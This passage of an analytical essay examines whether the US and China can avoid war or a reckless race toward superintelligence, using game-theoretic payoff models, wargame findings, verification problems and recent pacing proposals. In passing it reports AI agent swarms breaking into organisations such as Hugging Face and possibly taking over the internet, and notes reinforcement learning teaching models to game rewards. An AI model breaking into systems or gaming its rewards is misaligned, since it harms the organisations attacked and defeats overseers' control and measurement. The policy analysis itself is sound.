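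The AI Frontiers article gives a more basic reason to expect rivals to resort to sabotage anyway. It argues that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. If so, the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments might as well manage it openly. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online post about the proposal, was uneasy about this style of argument and thought that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang kept presenting things they wanted to happen as inevitable, as if to make them come true. A famous proposal that assumes governments will bomb each other's data centres could give them the idea if they aren't already planning it.

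Besides threats, the dangers of AI itself might hold rivals back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games, then adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Root concludes that these dangers could create conditions for rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation.

Mazarr would rather make attacks pointless than threaten them. He suggests that the United States and China watch each other's progress closely and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also thinks the United States should keep up in AI and make its data centres and infrastructure harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Unlike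 a promise, resilience helps a government even if it doesn't trust its rival.

Protection for data centres takes years to build, however, and a rival can watch the construction. If Brill's data centres will be safe underground by next spring, Arden has to attack before then or give up the option. Protecting them could therefore provoke the attack that Brill fears, at least if Arden already considers Brill's AI a mortal threat. Brill would do better to start early, before Arden sees the project as a threat, or to combine protection with reassurance about how it will use its AI.

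Mazarr doubts that either country feels that threatened. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than at others, so no single moment would give one country an absolute advantage. He adds that American officials assume they are ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a long contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He seems right about current attitudes. But METR's estimate of tenfold growth a year suggests that small steps could still bring fast change, and Mazarr accepts that leaders could become alarmed if one clear threshold emerged.

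### Would a faster race be safer?

If governments are most dangerous when they can't tell what a rival's AI will do, it might be better to find out quickly, which is why Kreps wants to reach AGI sooner. She imagines governments and companies building their own AI systems to simulate crises, with common testing methods and similar formats for the results. Beijing and Washington would only have to get roughly similar forecasts of, say, where a naval blockade would lead, without having to trust each other or share their models.

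Kreps admits that AI systems make mistakes and that leaders who trust a false forecast could escalate a crisis by accident. Two governments with the same forecast could also both be wrong. She wants armed forces to test AI systems early and agree on what to do when the systems fail.

Speed helps only if hurrying doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose the uncertain period would last ten years at a careful pace, with a 2% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 18%. If the countries hurry and the period lasts three years at the same annual risk, the total falls to about 6%. But if hurrying raises the annual risk to 7%, the total is about 20%, which is worse than at the careful pace. The total risk is the same at either pace if hurrying raises the annual risk to about 6.5%, more than three times the original.

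Better forecasts would also do nothing about the commitment problem, which can arise even when everyone reads the situation correctly. A simulation that showed Arden exactly how far it was about to fall behind could make an attack more likely. Kreps has a good answer to wars that begin with a misunderstanding, but when a war begins with a correct prediction, speed is a disadvantage because it leaves less time to adjust to the shift in power through bargaining.

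### What players do when they fall behind

Nobody can observe leaders facing a rival's superintelligence, so researchers have asked people to play those leaders. The longest-running effort is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours.

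Players formed four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represented two years, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others were choosing. Teams could steal secrets, sign treaties, blockade Taiwan or do almost anything else they could think of, and a facilitator decided the results. If a team built AI that could transform society as much as the steam engine did, a dice roll usually helped decide whether it was safe.

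Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from winning. Players sometimes did this even when the leader had done very good safety work, because they feared that the winner would permanently impose its values on them. This resembles Arden's attack on a careful Brill. In around a third of the most recent games, the need for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which included seizing its chip factories. In a few games, someone used nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the outcome, and it usually made the AI less safe by destroying safety research and giving everyone a reason to rush.

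The games also lend some support to people who fear the race itself. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it. No team that was ready to release its most advanced AI held back over safety, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. When two American companies raced each other and ignored safety, China was more likely to respond with a military attack. In those games, haste gave China a reason to attack that a careful project might not have.

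Running the games made the three facilitators much more worried about war. Although they live in Britain and the United States and are committed to Western values, they also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They came to see guarantees of independence, for democracies and non-democracies alike, as critical to a good outcome. Players found these guarantees hard to negotiate at the last minute. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and in those that did, somebody usually cheated.

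This is weak evidence about how often real governments would attack. The game's designers also decided what happened in it and wrote about it, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, though real progress later caught up. Most players were interested in AI, many were in Britain, and few can have known how a Chinese leader would think. They could also attack without risking the loss of a real city. The game is better evidence of how a war could begin, because it shows that careful engineering by the leader in AI may not reassure a rival who fears the leader's power.

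RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises asked people to advise the American government after someone had developed AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that beliefs about AGI matter as much as AGI itself. It also suggests that the officials most alarmed by a rival's progress might leave the least time to question whether they were right.

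We have learned less from real attacks on data centres than from the exercises. Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, which shows that a government at war may treat them as targets and that missiles and drones can reach them. But the Gulf states have no nuclear weapons, and Iran was already fighting. An American or Chinese leader would have to start a war with a nuclear power and do enough damage to delay a large, scattered AI industry.

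Mueller warns that AI facilities could be attacked in a war unrelated to AI. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, either might strike the other's data centres to weaken its economy and its army. The strikes would set back AI development in both countries, but they wouldn't be evidence that fear of a rival's AI had caused the war.

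## Can rivals agree to hold back?

If the United States and China will race whatever happens, knowing that racing is dangerous does little good, and each country may as well try to win. People who think the race itself is the main danger therefore have to show that both countries could slow down. Whether they could do so depends largely on what each would gain by hurrying while the other was careful.

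### What a country gains by hurrying alone

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either hurries, both lose c, which represents the extra risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

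Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Arden's payoffs are then:

| | If haste costs 10 | If haste costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only Arden hurries | 74 | 44 |
| Only Brill hurries | 26 | −4 |
| Both hurry | 50 | 20 |

When the loss from haste is 10, Arden does better by hurrying, whatever Brill does. Brill reasons the same way, so both hurry and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept quiet.

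When the penalty for haste is 40, Arden would still hurry if Brill did, because it would get 20 rather than −4. But if Brill is careful, Arden prefers to be careful too, since hurrying alone would get it only 44. There are now two stable outcomes, both careful or both hurrying, and the countries only have to settle on the first, which is better.

The two games differ in whether hurrying alone beats being careful together. It does when

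(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is a country's average gain from the better chance of being first, which here is 0.3 × 80, or 24. A government is in a prisoner's dilemma if it puts the harm from haste below 24, but not if it puts it above. A stronger belief in loss of control can therefore take a government out of the prisoner's dilemma, as well as making the race look worse.

Katzke and Futerman call the second game a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence is one, because the winner too would risk war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. They illustrate it with payoffs like these, with Arden's first:

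| | Brill holds back | Brill races |
|---|---|---|
| Arden holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Arden races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, Arden should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that Brill will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement work.

That threshold is so low because they assume that joint restraint is worth ten times as much as a race. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the confidence in Brill that Arden needs to hold back is the gain from hurrying alone divided by the loss from haste. If the gain is 24 and the loss is 40, Arden has to be 60% sure that Brill won't hurry. If the loss is 100, 24% is enough. If the loss is less than 24, Arden will hurry even if it is certain that Brill won't.

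Both governments also have to see the danger. If Arden puts the harm from hurrying at 40 but Brill puts it at 10, Brill will hurry whatever Arden does, and Arden will hurry because it expects Brill to. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way, but acknowledge that real governments may not.

According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, President Trump told an audience in late September 2026 that there would be a winner and a loser in superintelligence and "you're probably not going to have a second place". He also says he isn't worried about AI causing human extinction. Together, these views imply a large difference between A and B and a small c. If he means what he says, the payoffs as he sees them put the United States in a prisoner's dilemma, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the actual danger.

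### Racing towards a disaster that both sides expect

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries would race even if they thought a catastrophe likely, because only the winner gets the prize while everyone shares the risk of extinction. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

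*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts the same argument in mathematical form. Suppose that a country loses 10 by deploying an AGI, that success is worth 60 to the country that deploys first and nothing to the other, and that there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 100. If Arden deploys first, it can expect 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30. If it lets Brill deploy first, it can expect −50. So Arden deploys, although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. If each country would lose 200 in a disaster, the figures become −80 and −100. Arden is still better off by 20 if it goes first, so the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't make it more careful.

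The calculation assumes that Brill will deploy if Arden doesn't, which is why it seems to contradict Katzke and Futerman. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than −30, so Arden would wait if it trusted Brill to wait too. The paper says it models a race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues model the choice made before one starts. The suicide region is therefore much like the bad outcome of a trust dilemma. It shows how hard a race would be to stop once trust was gone, but not that the countries could never have trusted each other.

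Fear of a disaster can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose Arden puts the chance of disaster at 50% if it deploys and 60% if Brill does. Going first then gives Arden an extra benefit equal to a tenth of the disaster's harm, so the benefit rises from 10 to 100 if the harm rises from 100 to 1,000. The paper calls this benefit the "saviour premium". A government or company that is terrified of losing control of AI may therefore race harder than one that barely thinks about the risk, as long as it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's.

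### What each danger requires of an agreement

An agreement can reduce the danger of racing only if it slows both sides down and each can check that the other has slowed. To reduce the danger of the shift in power, it has to keep relative power fairly steady or stop the winner from abusing its position. People who fear falling behind will also want to know which side the agreement leaves in front.

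A slowdown can sometimes help with both the race and the shift in power. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, a country's chance of winning fell by 50 percentage points over eighteen months, which was fast enough to cause a war. If both countries halved their speed, the same fall would take three years. At about 17 points a year, the decline would be too slow to make war worthwhile for the country losing ground.

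The terms of the slowdown matter a great deal, however. Suppose that Arden is six months ahead:

| Agreement | Effect on haste | Effect on relative power |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are for a year | Less haste until the year is over | Arden keeps its lead, which Brill may find intolerable |
| Neither may go beyond Arden's present level | Arden stops, but Brill can still hurry to catch up | Brill draws level in about six months |
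| Both go at half speed | Less haste on both sides | The gap stays the same, but Brill now needs a year to close it |
| The winner shares the benefits | Less haste, if losing no longer seems so bad | Less frightening, if the loser believes the promise |

A shared ceiling would reassure Brill but make Arden the declining side. Arden might refuse to sign, or sign and keep working in secret. The ceiling could also lead to more haste later. If the agreement collapsed just after Brill had caught up, the two countries would be level and would know it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors in that position take no precautions. The pause would have replaced the gap in power with a closer race, which would be more dangerous unless both countries had used the time to make their systems safer.

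An agreement to freeze AI development in both countries would give engineers time to be careful, but the country in second place would have to accept that position for as long as the agreement lasted. The United States would probably be more willing to sign it than China.

### Catching a cheat in time

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Suppose two countries have agreed to be careful, and each will hurry from then on if it sees the other hurrying. If we ignore what they earn from AI in the meantime, a country that cheats gets the advantage of 24 only if AGI arrives before its rival notices. But it is certain to suffer the harm of haste, because whoever builds AGI will now do so in a hasty race.

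If the harm from haste is 10, a country gains from cheating only if its chance of building AGI unnoticed is above 10/24, or about 42%. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, the chance that it arrives is 14% within three months and 46% within a year. Inspectors could therefore protect the agreement if they caught cheating within three months, but not if they took a year. The agreement can hold even though the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. But the monthly chance rises as AGI gets closer, so an agreement that has held for years could fail when the countries need it most.

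Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which rivals recognised a common danger and held back. The convention is a discouraging precedent in one respect, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union, a signatory, secretly went on making biological weapons, including the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may also make it less safe by exposing its secrets. The problem is smaller when inspectors can easily tell the weapon from civilian technology and when the weapon isn't part of a country's ordinary economy and armed forces.

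AI in general fails both tests, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty that covers all of it. They think a treaty on superintelligence alone has much better prospects. A project to build a superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can detect, and no economy would depend on the technology yet because it wouldn't exist. Katzke and Futerman would supplement the satellites with whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips.

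Katzke and Futerman made that argument in December 2024, and it has since become less convincing. The companies closest to superintelligence now sell the models they develop to the public, and much of their progress comes from using those models to do research. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Inspectors would need to see what happens inside the companies, where the risk of exposing secrets is greatest. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or learned to train models with far less computing power.

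Successful inspections could also prompt a rush to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a leader can be careful if inspections show that its rival is years behind, but a laggard that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system at once because it otherwise expects to lose everything. The paper therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the prize.

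### Sharing the prize

Sharing works by making winning less important. In the first example, where haste carries a penalty of 10, if the winner gives 25 of its 100 to the loser, winning is worth 75 and losing is worth 45. The gain from hurrying alone falls from 24 to 9, which is less than the penalty, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma even if nobody becomes more afraid of AI.

The share has to be larger if a race is already under way and neither country expects the other to wait. In the example with a 50% chance of disaster, the first country to deploy would have to give the other about 45% of the prize for both to wait as long as their combined interests require. As the disaster gets worse, the necessary share approaches half. One way to arrange this is a windfall clause, an advance commitment to distribute exceptionally large gains from AI.

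But the winner might not pay, which is Fearon's commitment problem. The loser would need something the winner couldn't easily take back, such as its own advanced chips or a nuclear deterrent that still worked, rather than a written promise. Money might not be enough either, because a rich country can still be unable to defend itself against its neighbour.

The paper also considers requiring a developer to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster would cost either country. Nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe, according to the paper, though smaller deposits might discourage smaller risks. Such a rule would be easier to impose on companies than on the United States or China, since no higher authority could collect from a government.

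### Amodei's plan for pacing

The most detailed recent plan for slowing down comes from Amodei, the head of a company in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer, as it increasingly helped to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

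By pacing, Amodei means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spend the time on alignment. He proposes three steps, which governments and companies needn't take strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its competitors.
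2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need their governments' help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators in the first step could observe work inside companies that satellites can't see, at least in American companies. The second step relies on governments to hold all their companies to the same rule. Only the third step deals with the race between the United States and China, and it is the vaguest of the three.

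In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible American law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development more generally. He still rejects a complete halt, because he thinks it is infeasible, would deprive people of great benefits and could let authoritarian states build AI first.

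*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* names Amodei, Altman and Musk as people who justify racing by their belief that they are safer than their rivals. Amodei denies that he wants to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic tries to set an example that other companies will copy to compete for staff and customers. But he concedes that the example works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. So the saviour premium describes at least part of Anthropic's position, even if Amodei's motives are as he says.

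The same paper predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the winner will still take everything. The Hugging Face break-in is an early test, and so far the prediction has been more accurate for governments than for companies. The break-in helped change Amodei's mind, and OpenAI paused some of its work, but Trump kept promising to win.

Amodei's plan would do much more to reduce haste than to reassure China. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with Beijing on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, which would let American companies slow down without giving up their lead. Someone who fears falling behind could accept that, but a Chinese official who fears the shift in power would notice, much as the experts in the Global Times did, that the plan offers a safer world in which America stays ahead.

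The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raised a related objection to Amodei's earlier writing. It agrees with him about the scale of the danger but argues that the rules must also cover countries outside a democratic coalition. It calls for the UN General Assembly to start a process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and for a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give China and many smaller countries a reason to take part. But if Amodei is right that a swarm could take over the internet within a year, a new UN body would probably come too late.

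After more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July to prepare for a slowdown, the Institute for Progress recommended that it use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. This may be a quicker way to start, because the two countries could do it before deciding whether to slow down, and it would give them the option.

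### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with measuring them

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

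To enforce such limits, developers would need a common measure of ability, since arms control usually depends on counting something. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, a number that measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

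Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This objection is serious because reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards, so developers could respect the limit and still build more dangerous systems.

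Shared limits of this kind would also let competitors catch up, because the leading company would have to wait at each limit until it could show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic may be willing to let each other catch up this way, but the US government would be much less likely to accept it if the competitor were Chinese.

### Preparing for a race that nobody stops

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, "AGI Rideout," that needs no agreement between rivals. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make sure it can survive the transition whoever gets there first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons,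 so that an attack would gain the enemy little. They took the idea from developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

Mazarr takes a similar approach and gives more detail. The United States could hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them against physical and cyber attack, and build spares. It could also prepare the public and essential services to keep going during disruptions. An attacker would then have to expect retaliation. Mazarr adds that the United States should visibly hold back in using new AI capabilities, so that others don't conclude it means to subjugate them.

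In the model by Abraham and colleagues, resilience raises B, the value of coming second. If it raised B from 20 to 70 in the first example, the gain from hurrying alone would fall to 9, just as it did when the winner shared the prize. But here Arden has protected itself, so it doesn't have to rely on Brill's promise. That makes Rideout a good answer to the commitment problem, as long as it's possible to protect against a far more capable rival.

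Frelinger and Mueller's proposals are a weaker answer to racing. Better defences against cyberattack would help against a runaway AI as well as against China, but Frelinger and Mueller don't ask anyone to build more slowly, and hiding data centres would make a later agreement harder to verify. If loss of control is the greatest danger, a country that survived everything its rival did could still be ruined by its own AI.

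### Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi have talked about AI twice since September 2026, and neither meeting produced a slowdown. At the end of a three-day summit in Washington that month, their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News. They scheduled separate talks on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

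An incident channel could prevent an accidental war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, as agents broke into other organisations in 2026, Washington could call Beijing before anyone mistook it for an attack. Both governments benefit even if they keep racing, which is probably why they could agree on the channel. Wang Zichen of the Centre for China and Globalisation saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship more durably stable. Such contacts might eventually build some of the confidence needed to resolve a trust dilemma, but the channel doesn't limit what either country may build.

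Three days after the summit, Trump and the heads of several American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered the government to use it. IANS reports that the companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the process. OpenAI's outside assessments help it meet the accord. The accord isn't legally enforceable, but it leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the head of Microsoft attended but didn't sign. The accord resembles Amodei's first step but lacks the limits on pace in his second.

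Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi's position sounds closer to an agreement, but China would give up little by adopting it. A country that is behind loses less by proposing restraint than the leader would by accepting it, and a government can promise to keep its AI under human control while building it as fast as it can. Xi's sincerity would be easier to judge if he offered to let inspectors into China's largest data centres.
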